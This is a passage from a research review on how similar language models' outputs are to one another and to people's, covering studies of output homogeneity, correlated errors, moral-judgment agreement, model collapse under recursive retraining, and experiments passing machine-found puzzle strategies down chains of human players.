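Researchers could adapt the games to test moral opinions. Minegishi and colleagues rotated the labels among the models, so that a label's spelling couldn't explain why it won. An experimenter could do the same with positions on a dilemma, assigning each position to each model in turn and repeating every discussion several times. If the winner changed between identical repeats, chance would play a large part. If one position won whichever model started with it, the cause would be a shared bias or better arguments. If the winner was whichever position the strongest model was assigned, the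 group would be following that model.

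## How different the models are from one another

Mixing models can change where a chain ends only to the extent that the models' priors differ. Two models with nearly the same prior will usually end near it whether they work alone or take turns. Each mixed-model experiment used only a few models, and some of the mixed groups still lost diversity. Larger surveys have put the same open-ended questions to dozens of models, and the answers reflect the models' priors fairly directly. Answers from different models clearly resemble each other, but researchers disagree about how much of that resemblance any group of writers would show when answering the same question.

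### Artificial Hivemind

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 prompts from real conversations with chatbots and checked that each allowed many good answers. One asked for a metaphor about time, another for a short description of a collection of slim iPhone cases. They collected 50 answers to each prompt from each of more than 70 models, and report on 25 in detail. They compared pairs of answers by the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

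For pairs of different models, the average cosine similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and a large Qwen model, from two Chinese companies, scored 0.82, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o scored 0.81. These scores are not the proportion of words or ideas the models shared, and whether they are high depends on what they are compared with.

Some of the overlap was word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began a description of the phone cases with "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues also found that the 50 most similar answers to each prompt came from about eight models on average. In their best-known example, the metaphors about time fell into two clusters, a large one that compared time to a river and a small one that compared it to a weaver.

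### A reassessment of the evidence

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time and 11 other topics, and reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models. They found that the original two clusters depended on reducing the embeddings to two dimensions for plotting. In the new data, two dimensions captured only 25 to 41 per cent of the variation. When they applied three clustering methods to the full embeddings, they found at least four clusters for every topic.

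As a check that didn't rely on embeddings, they had Claude Fable 5 record what each answer compared time to. An answer could contain several comparisons.

| Time compared to | 15 newer models | 43 original models |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| A weaver or weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The original description was therefore wrong, but correcting it hardly makes the models look more varied. They had one favourite metaphor instead of two, followed by many rare ones. Much of the variety among the newer models came from answers that offered several metaphors to choose from, and five of the 15 models produced most of those answers. Of the answers that gave a single metaphor, 85 per cent used the river. Time was also a favourable example for the original claim, because it was one of the least diverse of the 12 topics.

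The second objection is that Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which have a median similarity of only about 0.11. Almost any two sensible answers to one question would score higher, because they share a subject, a vocabulary and a format. One version of *Artificial Hivemind* concedes that the unrelated pairs only give a sense of the scale.

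Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They separated the ideas by clustering the embeddings of answers to 50 prompts, and by having Claude Fable 5 label the answers to 15 prompts. The different-idea pairs had a median similarity of 0.72 with clustering and 0.70 with labelling. Similarity exceeded 0.8, the level that the original work treated as convergence, in 32 per cent of these pairs with clustering and 20 per cent with labelling. In one of the original experiments, 61 per cent of pairs had exceeded 0.8, two to three times as many, so some excess similarity remained.

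But those 61 per cent were pairs of answers from the same model, so the remaining excess mainly reflects models repeating themselves. The original averages for pairs of different models were 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.70 to 0.72 for different ideas. By this rough comparison, the least similar pairs of models score about the same as two different ideas, and the most similar pairs score about 0.1 higher.

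The new comparison also has problems. It leaves out every pair of answers with the same idea, but any group of people would repeat some ideas, so even a varied group would probably score above it. It also uses only text from models, so if the models share a style, that style makes answers with different ideas look more similar and hides part of the convergence.

The count of eight models among the 50 most similar answers is equally hard to interpret. All 50 answers would come from one model if each model wrote only in its own distinctive way, and from about 22 models if a model's identity made no difference. Eight falls between these, and nobody knows what the count would be if 25 people had written the answers.

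People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. They conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish the effect but leave open whether it is real.

The two groups also disagree about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues found that answers remained similar even with min-p, a way of choosing words that is supposed to increase variety, and argued that developers need to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that there is no good evidence that min-p increases variety, and that rewording the prompt works better. When they asked each model to write as a poet known for startling imagery, a measure of the number of independent directions in which the answers varied rose from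 13.8 to 44.8. The most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 per cent to about 35, although the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly. They didn't test the quality of the answers.

Most of this gain came from more variety within each model's own answers, which isn't a reason to mix models. The rewordings had a smaller effect on the differences between the models' average answers, and on one of three measures those differences didn't grow at all. A better prompt may therefore add more variety to a single model's answers than it adds to the benefit of switching between models.

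### Models compared with people

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) includes human answers for comparison. The researchers took 30 prompts in each of 13 languages from a public collection, where at least three volunteers had answered each prompt. They collected 50 answers to every prompt from each of 23 models in five families, and compared the answers using the same embedding model as the original study.

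| Two answers to the same prompt | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| From the same model | 0.857 |
| From different models | 0.750 |
| From different people | 0.657 |

On all 390 prompts, switching models produced more variety than asking one model again. It closed a little over half the gap between one model's answers and the answers of different people. But 245 of the 253 pairs of models were more alike than people were, and the other eight pairs all included one of two very small models that often wrote nonsense in languages other than English. Choosing models from different families didn't remove the similarity, which averaged 0.717 even between the least similar families. Basque was the only language in which people's answers were more alike than those of different models.

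The comparison with people is less certain than the benefit of switching. The models' answers were on average four times as long as the volunteers', and longer answers have more room to cover the same points. Davey and colleagues found that shortening the answers hardly changed the results for repeated answers from one model, but they didn't run this check for different models. If some volunteers had pasted in chatbot answers, that would have the opposite effect, making people look more similar than they are.

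The size of the benefit from switching is also uncertain. Five Qwen models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and Davey and colleagues included this reasoning in the embeddings. Two answers from one of these models would then look alike partly because both contain reasoning, while an answer from most other models would look different because it contains none. The study included only models whose weights are public, so it did not test GPT, Claude or Gemini.

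### What another model adds

The drawbacks of similarity are clearer in forecasting, because forecasts can be right or wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, while the paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

Suppose that *n* forecasters are equally accurate and unbiased, and that their errors all have the same correlation *r* with each other. Averaging their forecasts then reduces the error variance as much as averaging this number of fully independent forecasters would:

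n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The table applies the formula to the models' correlation and to 0.2, the middle of the range for people.

| Forecasters averaged | Worth, if r = 0.77 | Worth, if r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| No limit | 1.3 | 5.0 |

Under these assumptions, a panel of such models, however large, would never be worth more than 1.3 independent ones. The contrast with people is probably overstated, though, because part of the correlation comes from the events themselves. Two forecasters who both give an event a 60 per cent chance will make the same error whatever happens, even if they reasoned separately. For a fair comparison, people and models would need to answer the same questions.

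### Where the shared tendencies come from

Overlapping training data is an obvious explanation, since developers draw on much of the same public text, but the evidence for it is indirect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), nearly all pairs of models chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. Pairs with the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size agreed more, as one would expect if shared data or design leads to shared mistakes. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes. Davey and colleagues found that the better a model translated into a language, the more its answers in that language resembled each other. Both results are correlations, but they suggest that replacing weak models with strong ones could make a mixed chain less varied.

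A direct test of the data's effect would compare base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't yet been trained as assistants. This is difficult because base models don't reliably answer questions without special prompts, and the prompts affect the answers. For this reason, *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) analyses base models separately from later training stages.

The evidence is more direct for preference training, which teaches a model to produce the kinds of answers that raters prefer. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) followed two models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through the later stages of their training. The average distance between their outputs was 0.252 after they had learned from example answers, 0.172 after preference training, and 0.164 after a final stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. The two were built on different base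 models, so a common starting point can't explain why their outputs became more similar during preference training. However, both come from the Allen Institute for AI and may have learned from similar preference data, so the effect might be smaller for models from two companies with their own raters.

Preference training made the models' text more similar in meaning and wording, but it increased some differences in form and reduced others. Text from two models can therefore become more similar in content and still be easy to tell apart by its formatting.

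Jiang and colleagues suggest why preference training might have this effect. They had 25 people rate each of several hundred answers, and compared the ratings with those of reward models, which score answers during training. The reward models' scores matched the human ratings less closely when people considered the answers about equally good or disagreed about them. If a reward model scores one of two equally good answers higher, training will favour that answer, and models trained with similar reward models will tend to favour the same one.

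Stages other than preference training can also reduce variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared two versions of a model and measured how varied each one's own answers were. One version lost most of its variety while learning from example answers, and the other during preference training.

Training on other models' output could also make models more alike, since a model that learns from GPT's answers may pick up GPT's habits. Jiang and colleagues suggest this but don't test it. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that such training can't be ruled out for recent base models such as Llama and Mistral, and treats an older OpenAI model, davinci-002, as a cleaner example. This is a reason to suspect an effect, but it doesn't show how much similarity the training causes.

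### Agreement on moral questions

Embeddings are a poor measure of moral agreement because those of "The landlord should return the deposit" and "The landlord should keep the deposit" would probably be very similar. Studies of moral judgment therefore compare verdicts and reasons directly.

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave 500 short moral cases to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. Any two of these models gave the same verdict 91 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for two human annotators. The difference is small, and the human figure comes from only five annotators, three for each case. The cases were also fairly clear, which left little room for disagreement.

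Models from different developers disagree more on harder cases. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 scenarios to five models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. All five gave the same verdict on 79. On the other 21, agreement was close to chance, partly because these were by definition the scenarios on which at least one model dissented. When the models reasoned before answering, the average number of pairs that agreed on these 21 rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. Some of that rise would be expected even if reasoning had no effect, because scenarios selected for high disagreement tend to show less when retested. Madur wrote all the scenarios, many of which are variants of each other, and didn't ask people to judge them.

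A model's disagreements with other models can be stable. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested ten models from three developers on 18 dilemmas, using several forms of each question. The models ranked the dilemmas in broadly the same order, and when one model differed from the rest, it did so in every form of the question. This suggests a real difference in outlook, which a mixed chain could use.

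Larger differences appear when a request sets two values against each other. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated more than 300,000 such requests. One was for an exciting story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson. Claude Opus 4 scored how strongly each of 12 models' answers favoured each value, and the answers diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests. Claude models tended to give priority to ethical responsibility, Gemini to emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok to efficiency. Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to provoke disagreement, so the count doesn't show how often models differ in ordinary use. Ten of the 12 models came from two developers, and some disagreements were between models from the same company.

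Models can also agree on a verdict for different reasons, but the three models in the study by Machidon and colleagues gave reasons that were much more alike than people's. For each everyday action that they judged wrong, models and people chose from a list of ten principles, such as harm, honesty, keeping promises and respect. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the principles chosen averaged 0.69 between two models, 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a model and a person. If these models took turns rewriting a person's moral argument, they might keep its verdict but replace its reasons with ones that all three favour.

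## Models retrained on one another's output

The models in the experiments so far stayed the same, but in a training loop they change along with the text. A single model that repeatedly learns from its own output can suffer model collapse, in which its writing becomes poorer and less varied. Groups of models that learn from one another can deteriorate less than a single model, but they also tend to become more alike. Theoretical work suggests that their differences last only if each model keeps learning from human text that differs from the others'.

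### Collapse in a single model

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who first formalised model collapse, traced it to three kinds of error. A finite sample leaves out rare things, a model cannot represent every pattern in its data exactly, and training does not find the best possible version of the model. Sampling error alone can do a lot of damage. If one sentence in 100,000 uses a certain expression, a sample of 50,000 sentences has about a 61 per cent chance of missing it. A model trained on that sample will use the expression less, so the next sample is even more likely to miss it.

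Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, retrained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B for ten generations to find out what disappears first. In each generation, the latest model wrote 50,000 passages, and they trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. Since every generation began from the same original model, only the text carried changes forward. The experiment therefore resembles iterated learning with a shared prior more than a loop in which changes build up inside the models.

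Rare sentence patterns lost the most variety. The rarest quarter of 50 grammatical constructions kept 32 per cent of its original variety, while the most common quarter kept 88 per cent. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for basic sentence patterns. Writers often use rhetorical questions to blame someone ("What kind of landlord does that?"), so this loss could affect moral writing, but Guo and colleagues measured only grammatical form.

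The table gives three of their measures for English text from LLaMA-2. Systematicity is how consistently sentences with similar meanings have similar structures. The test of new combinations measures whether a model can interpret familiar words in unfamiliar arrangements.

| Measure | Start | Generation 3 | Generation 10 | Generation 10, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematicity | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
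| Accuracy on new combinations | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Share of verb forms that are regular | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

Systematicity rose before it fell, so a test after three generations would have made retraining look beneficial. When the researchers started from artificial text with perfectly regular grammar, systematicity ended at 0.33, close to the 0.31 for ordinary text, so the starting text had little lasting effect on this measure. They also report that the distribution of word frequencies narrowed, but this evidence is weaker because it rests on a fall in the Zipf exponent. The exponent measures how steeply frequency drops from common words to rare ones, and a lower value normally means that common words dominate less.

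The filter in the last column used a second, larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, to score passages rather than write them. It scored each passage on whether a reader could recover its information, whether it contradicted itself and whether a summary preserved its meaning. Guo and colleagues then kept the best 70 per cent. Keeping a random 70 per cent did not help, and systematicity still fell to 0.33. A check that used a model from a different family for scoring supported the result. Selecting passages by score therefore preserved structure without mixing text from different models, though it only slowed the loss of irregular verbs.

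### Splitting the data among several models

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether several models would withstand retraining better than one. They used two small models, OPT-125M and GPT-2, and a fixed collection of 0.8 million tokens from Wikipedia. They gave the whole collection to one copy of a model or split it at random into equal parts for 2, 4 or 16 copies. The loop then ran for ten rounds:

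1. Each copy trains on its own part.
2. Each copy reads passages of 128 tokens from its original part and writes a continuation of the same length for each.
3. The researchers combine all the continuations, shuffle them and deal them out equally.
4. Each copy continues its training on its new share.

The prompts in the second step are always human text, so the loop keeps some human influence even when the copies train only on model output.

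Hodel and West scored the copies by perplexity, which measures how badly a text surprises a model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

n is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the i-th token when predicting it. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The test text came from the same Wikipedia collection, but the copies never trained on it. A group's score is the average of its members' perplexities.

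After the first round, when all the training text was still human, the single model did best because it had trained on the most text. Its perplexity then rose quickly, and so did that of the group of two. The group of 16 started badly but improved over the ten rounds. To compare groups, Hodel and West averaged perplexity over all the rounds so far. On that measure, one model was best for up to three rounds with OPT-125M and up to two with GPT-2, while four models were best over all ten rounds with both. For a fixed number of rounds, adding models therefore improves performance up to a point and then worsens it. The best number of models rises with the number of rounds, and with OPT-125M it was still rising at round 20.

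Averaging over all rounds delays the point at which larger groups appear to win, because their poor start keeps counting against them. These invented perplexities show the effect:

| Round | One model | Sixteen models | One model, average so far | Sixteen models, average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| 2 | 40 | 48 | 35 | 49 |
| 3 | 50 | 46 | 40 | 48 |
| 4 | 60 | 44 | 45 | 47 |
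| 5 | 70 | 42 | 50 | 46 |

The sixteen models are ahead from the third round, but their average across rounds is better only from the fifth. That average suits someone who will use the models throughout, but it understates the advantage of a large group for someone who cares only about how the models end up.

With versions of OPT and GPT-2 nearly three times as large, the best number of copies over ten rounds rose from 4 to 16. Sixteen was the largest number tested, so the true optimum could be higher. More data had a less consistent effect, and for GPT-2 it lowered the best number of copies. It is unclear how many rounds of this loop correspond to one new generation of commercial models, so we cannot tell from these results when a single large model would stop being the better choice.

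### Less text or more variety

Splitting the data among 16 copies gives each one different text, but it also cuts each copy's training from 0.8 million to 0.05 million tokens per round. If training on the text in later rounds is harmful, a copy trained on a sixteenth as much of it may degrade less, regardless of what the other copies do.

Hodel and West accept that this is part of the explanation. They propose that training helps a model when the data are closer to real text than the model is, and harms it when they are further away. A model's own output teaches it little, but another copy's output may contain something it has not learned. Once the pooled text is poor enough to do harm, a model also benefits from getting less of it.

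Several of their additional experiments help to separate these explanations:

- A single copy that trained on smaller amounts of its own output reached similar perplexities to one that trained on larger amounts, so less text did not protect it.
- Two copies that both started with the full collection still collapsed, so a larger number of models did not protect them either.
- Two copies that started with different parts of the collection did better in every round than two that started with the same part. Each copy had the same amount of text, which supports the role of variety, but the group with different parts had twice as much human text to begin with.

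The researchers also trained some fresh copies of OPT-125M on the output of the single model and others on the pooled output of the 16 copies, and the two sets scored about the same. By this test, the larger group had not produced better text, but differed in how its members responded to the text. These results are therefore a reason for caution about expecting a varied group of models to leave a richer written record.

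Repetition also explains some of the decline. Each copy trains on its text five times per round, and the continuations in every round start from the same prompts. OPT-125M's test perplexity rose about as much when it was retrained repeatedly on the original human text as when it was retrained on its own output. GPT-2's perplexity rose more with its own output than with the human text.

The copies also differed only because they were randomly assigned different Wikipedia passages. Models from separate developers could differ more, because developers use different data, designs and preference training methods. But much of their data overlaps, and commercial models already give similar answers to many prompts. Hodel and West's diversity formula does not measure this similarity. When the models have equal shares, it returns the number of models in the group, so sixteen nearly identical models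 would score 16.

One experiment paired OPT-125M with GPT-2, which is the closest this research comes to mixing models from separate developers. Each model did better in this pair than when paired with a copy of itself, even though all the models first trained on the same text. This is good evidence that differences between model families can help, but it covers only pairs of small, old models.

Perplexity is also a limited measure of variety because a model scores well by matching Wikipedia, so it could stop writing moral accusations with hardly any effect on its score. Hodel and West also measured the spread of perplexity scores within each group, and took a wide spread as a sign of variety. Larger groups had a wider spread, but the spread narrowed in every group between the first round and the last.

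### Learning from a shared pool

When models start with different knowledge, convergence can mean that they are learning from one another. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively*, trained one copy of OPT-350M on school mathematics problems and two others on different sets of science questions. They then retrained the three copies for 15 rounds. In some runs, half of each copy's training data came from the pooled output of all three.

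In those runs, the copies improved at one another's subjects until their scores on each subject were almost the same. For example, one copy's average loss on another's task fell from about 3 to about 2 (a perplexity of about 20 to about 7), which brought it level with the specialist. Vu and colleagues describe this as both a benefit and a form of homogenisation. Copies with equal scores may still have given different answers.

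Their mathematical model shows why sharing can help. Each model fits a linear equation to its own data, some public data and the pooled output of all the models from the previous round. If a model's own data leave part of the equation undetermined, the pooled output can supply that part without any developer sharing private data. In a simulation with four models, a small or moderate share of pooled output made all of them more accurate, and the gain was largest when their private data carried the most weight. When the models trained only on pooled output, random errors accumulated from round to round and the models never stabilized.

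The accuracy results assume that all the human data reflect one underlying truth and that each model learns a different part of it. This assumption is reasonable for arithmetic but doubtful for moral writing from communities that disagree, where converging on a common answer could remove disagreements instead of filling gaps in what each model has learned.

### Networks of models

Real models do not all draw equally on one pool. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, describe them as a network in which each model i trains on this mixture:

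human data of i + λᵢ × Σ wᵢⱼ × output of j

Here λᵢ is the amount of model output relative to human data, so λᵢ = 1 means equal amounts of each. The weight wᵢⱼ is the share of that output that comes from model j, which can be model i itself. For each model i, the weights add up to 1.

Suppose another round of retraining would leave the network unchanged. This state is stable if small disturbances die out. Wei and colleagues assign each model an amplification factor, gᵢ in this report's notation, which is an upper limit on how strongly a small change in the text the model receives can affect the retrained model. The factor rises with λᵢ and is lower when human data determine the model more firmly. They multiply gᵢ by wᵢⱼ for every pair i, j and arrange the results in a matrix. Disturbances die out if the matrix's spectral radius, its long-run growth factor per round, is less than 1.

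For two models that train only on human data and each other's output, the spectral radius is √(g₁ × g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are the models' growth factors. If the factors are 1.5 and 0.5, the spectral radius is 0.87, which is below 1, so the pair is stable. The first model would fail this condition if it trained on its own output, because its growth factor would then be 1.5. If the factors are 1.5 and 0.9, the spectral radius is 1.16, so the pair may be unstable even though the second model met the condition alone. These examples treat the factors as fixed, but they also depend on which models are in the network. A loop that fails the condition may still be stable, because the condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary.

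A stable network can still have very little diversity. To illustrate this, Wei and colleagues take two models whose human data would put them at 1 and −1 on some scale. If each trains on equal amounts of its own human data and the other's output, they settle at 1/3 and −1/3. In symmetrical networks whose models all use the same λ and reproduce their training mixture accurately, the share of the original spread that survives is at most

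1 / (1 + λ × μ)

where μ, the algebraic connectivity, is low when the network contains groups with only weak links between them. The next table applies their equations to three networks. In the last one, four models form two pairs, with different human data for each pair. Each model takes 95 per cent of its model-written text from its partner and 5 per cent from a model in the other pair.

| Model output in training data | Two models, each using the other's output | Two models, both using an equal pool | Two weakly linked pairs |
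|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 80% | 98% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% | 91% |
| 90% | 5% | 10% | 53% |

Each percentage is the share of the original difference between the two models, or the two pairs, that remains. Lasting diversity therefore requires different human data, a substantial share of that data in every round, and limited exchange between groups. If all the models learn from the same human data and can reproduce it equally well, the theory allows a stable state in which they do not differ.

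Wei and colleagues also retrained four image generators, giving some of them photographs of only certain animals or vehicles. Higher shares of model output and denser links generally made the generators more alike, as the theory predicts. Generators trained in isolation were an exception, but their diversity came from instability, as each went wrong in a different way. They would have scored well on diversity alone, as did the nonsense in the experiments by Kong and colleagues. Wei and colleagues ran each image experiment only once, and the theory covers small disturbances around a settled state, so neither the experiments nor the theory shows how a large network of language models would develop from the start.

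### Keeping human data in the loop

In the first studies of model collapse, researchers discarded the human data and trained each new model only on the previous model's output. Vu and colleagues consider this unrealistic. Published accounts of how Llama, GPT and Phi were trained suggest that developers reuse older data and add new text from the web. Earlier work that Vu and colleagues review found that keeping the original data can stop errors from growing without limit.

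In Hodel and West's experiments, replacing 10 per cent of the model-written text with original Wikipedia text in every round lowered perplexity. The single model improved the most, so splitting the data among several models had a smaller advantage, though it still helped. The best number of models still rose with the number of rounds, much as before. They conclude that diversity among models matters more than this improvement in the data, but they tried only one proportion. With half or nine-tenths human text, adding models might help much less.

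Without human data, training two models on each other's output may not prevent a loss of variety, even if the models do completely different jobs. In *Convergence Dynamics and Stabilization Strategies of Co-Evolving Generative Models*, Gao and Li (2025) analyse a simple loop between a text model and an image model. The text model chooses from a fixed list of texts, and the image model draws a picture for the chosen text. If only the text model learns, it ends up producing a single text every time, unless the pictures give no clue to which text produced them. If only the image model learns, its pictures for each text become nearly identical. When both learn, each one's loss of variety speeds up the other's.

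The loss of diversity can be slow. When each update uses N samples, the text model's expected diversity falls by at most 1/N of its value per update. With 100 samples, at least about 37 per cent would remain after 100 updates. Gao and Li prove that randomly adding outside texts keeps the text model's diversity above a fixed level, and that adding users' pictures does the same for the image model. They represent the text model as a short table of probabilities, so the proof applies to a much simpler system than a language model.

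In Perfors and Navarro's simulations, outside observations made different chains converge because all the learners saw the same world. In Wei and colleagues' networks, human data keep models different from one another if each model has a different source. Adding the same human archive to every model's training data may therefore prevent collapse but still make the models more alike. For moral writing, who wrote the texts in the archive would matter as well as how many there were.

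Released models do not appear to be collapsing so far. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) compared the factual claims in 1.7 million responses from 27 language models on 155 topics related to 12 countries. It reports that the diversity of these claims had increased substantially over three years, although larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. Results from closed loops are therefore a poor guide to what commercial models will do. The increase does not show that training on model output is harmless, because developers changed many other things over the same period.

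### Why fixed and retrained models can behave differently

A fixed model brings the same habits to every new text, but a model that is retrained can learn from another model's output. The benefit Hodel and West found depends partly on this learning, so it may not appear in the telephone games with fixed models. Mixing might slow the decline of models in a training loop without making any chain of rewrites more faithful to the original text.

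A training loop also works with thousands of texts at once. If a model drops the accusation from a tenant's letter, the next model may still learn to write accusations from other letters in the training data. In a chain of rewrites, nothing restores the lost accusation. The two processes can therefore give opposite results. Accusations could remain common in the training data even if every letter put through a chain of rewrites lost its own, or they could gradually become rarer in new writing even if each letter kept its own through a few rewrites.

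Results for fixed models can fail in the other direction because they assume that each model's prior stays the same. With fixed priors, learners A and B can alternate between 0.83 and 0.72 indefinitely. If developers retrained both on their shared output, the priors would change, and the alternation could shrink or vanish. A mixed chain that works well with this year's models might do little with next year's if those have been trained on one another's output.

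Researchers could test the connection by saving the copies from Hodel and West's loop after every round and running telephone games with the saved versions. If chains through the 16 copies produced more varied final outputs than chains through the single model, and the gap grew with each round of retraining, then the benefit seen in training would extend to transmission.

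## Machine contributions passed down chains of people

People who rework a machine's output may erase its contribution or pass it on. Levin Brinkmann's group at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development observed both outcomes in puzzles where a machine's approach could earn more points than people's usual one. In the first experiment, the machine's advantage had almost disappeared after two people. In the second, most groups still had the machine's strategy after four generations of learners. The machines were small puzzle-solving programs and participants did not pass on any text, so the experiments are more relevant to copying a good example than to retelling.

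### A better solution that disappeared

In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022), Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues gave people networks of six nodes joined by arrows. Two arrows led out of each node, and each arrow was worth −100, −20, 20 or 140 points. Players first watched the previous player's route through the same network and saw its score. They then had 15 seconds to choose their own route of eight moves, with the whole network visible.

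The researchers ran two chains of eight players on each of 800 networks. One chain contained only people, and in the other an algorithm took the second position. The 177 participants each played up to 80 rounds, always on a new network, and nobody told them whether a person or an algorithm had produced the route they watched.

People playing such games tend to stop considering a route once it involves a large loss, even if the loss leads to larger gains. The researchers described this habit, called aversive pruning, with a simple formula:

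value of a move = points for the move + k × value of the best continuation

Here k is the share of the future that the player takes into account. In a pilot study, k was about 0.80 for people after most moves, but only 0.55 after a loss of 100 points. The researchers gave the algorithm the opposite bias, with k at 0.50 after most moves and 0.95 after a large loss. They also tuned it to score about as well as a person overall, so it differed from people in its bias more than in its skill.

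Suppose one move loses 100 points and has a continuation worth 300, while another gains 20 and has a continuation worth 100. The first is better because it totals 200 points and the second totals 120. With the human values of k in the formula, the first move scores 65 and the second 100, so a typical person would choose the worse one. With the algorithm's values, the scores are 185 and 70.

The human bias lowered scores on half of the networks and raised them on the other half. On the networks where it lowered scores, the person directly after the algorithm scored 30.8 points more than would otherwise be expected (95 per cent interval 15.2 to 46.4). Scores on these networks normally rose by 3.9 points from one player to the next, so the algorithm briefly added about as much as eight more players would have. The second person after the algorithm had an advantage of 13.2 points, but the interval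 includes zero (−2.3 to 28.8), and later players had no detectable advantage.

The weighting formula for learners A and B would predict roughly this. If each person preserves the same share of an unusual contribution, a fall from 30.8 to 13.2 points means that share is 43 per cent. The next two people would then have advantages of about 6 and 2 points, too small for the experiment to detect.

Players copied more moves from routes with higher scores. But Brinkmann and colleagues found that, among routes with equal scores, players copied about 17 per cent fewer moves from the algorithm's routes than from human ones. The players didn't know which routes came from the algorithm, so prejudice against machines can't explain the difference. In the chains of people alone, players also copied slightly less from routes with more large losses. Players apparently found the algorithm's routes unappealing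 for the same reason that they rarely produced such routes themselves.

The researchers then simulated chains they hadn't tried with people, in which humans and algorithms take random turns throughout. Scores settled between those of the two unmixed chains, and at a higher level when the simulated players judged solutions only by score. A single algorithm near the start made no lasting difference, because the influence of early members eventually disappears in these chains.

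### A strategy that most groups kept

For the second experiment, reported in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) changed the puzzle and let people choose whom to learn from. They divided 1,155 participants among 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Half the populations contained only people. In the other half, three machine players joined five people in the first generation, and all later players were human.

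Each network now had 12 nodes, and a player choosing ten moves could see only the arrows leading out of the current node. The largest gains, of 400 points, became available only after three losses of 50. A player who accepted these losses early could earn up to 7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650 points, compared with at most 10 × 200 = 2,000 for one who avoided losses. The machine players found this strategy by practising on 1,000 networks in about five minutes, whereas the people in the first generation had time to practise on six networks.

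Each participant in the later generations went through four stages:

1. They practised alone on two networks.
2. They saw the average scores of five players drawn at random from the previous generation, and chose one as a teacher. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones.
3. On each of four networks, they watched the teacher's moves, repeated them, tried the network themselves and compared the results.
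4. They solved four new networks, which the next generation could watch.

Because the last four networks were new, a learner couldn't repeat a teacher's route and had to pick up the general rule of taking losses early.

One of the 600 people in the human-only populations discovered the strategy, in the fourth generation, and four others then learned it. Nobody in the other 14 human-only populations found it. In all 15 mixed populations, at least one person used it in the second generation, and in nine, somebody was still using it in the fifth.

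In the second generation of the mixed populations, 90 per cent of participants chose a machine as their teacher, compared with the 37.5 per cent expected if they had picked at random. By the last generation, every player descended from a machine through a chain of teachers. This was also true in the six populations that had lost the strategy, so descent from a machine doesn't show that a player behaved like one.

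A population counted as having kept the strategy if its best player averaged more than 2,000 points, even if the other seven did not. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries in Human Populations* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports the average scores, which give a fuller picture.

| Average score | Second generation | Fifth generation |
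|---|---|---|
| Mixed populations | 1,887 | 1,815 |
| Human-only populations | 1,482 | 1,586 |
| Difference | 405 | 229 |

The difference shrank by 43 per cent over three generations, more because the human-only populations improved than because the mixed ones got worse. Six of the 15 populations lost the strategy over three handovers. The researchers call it "permanently" preserved in the other nine, but five generations are too few to establish that. If losses continued at the same rate, about half of the remaining populations would lose it every four generations.

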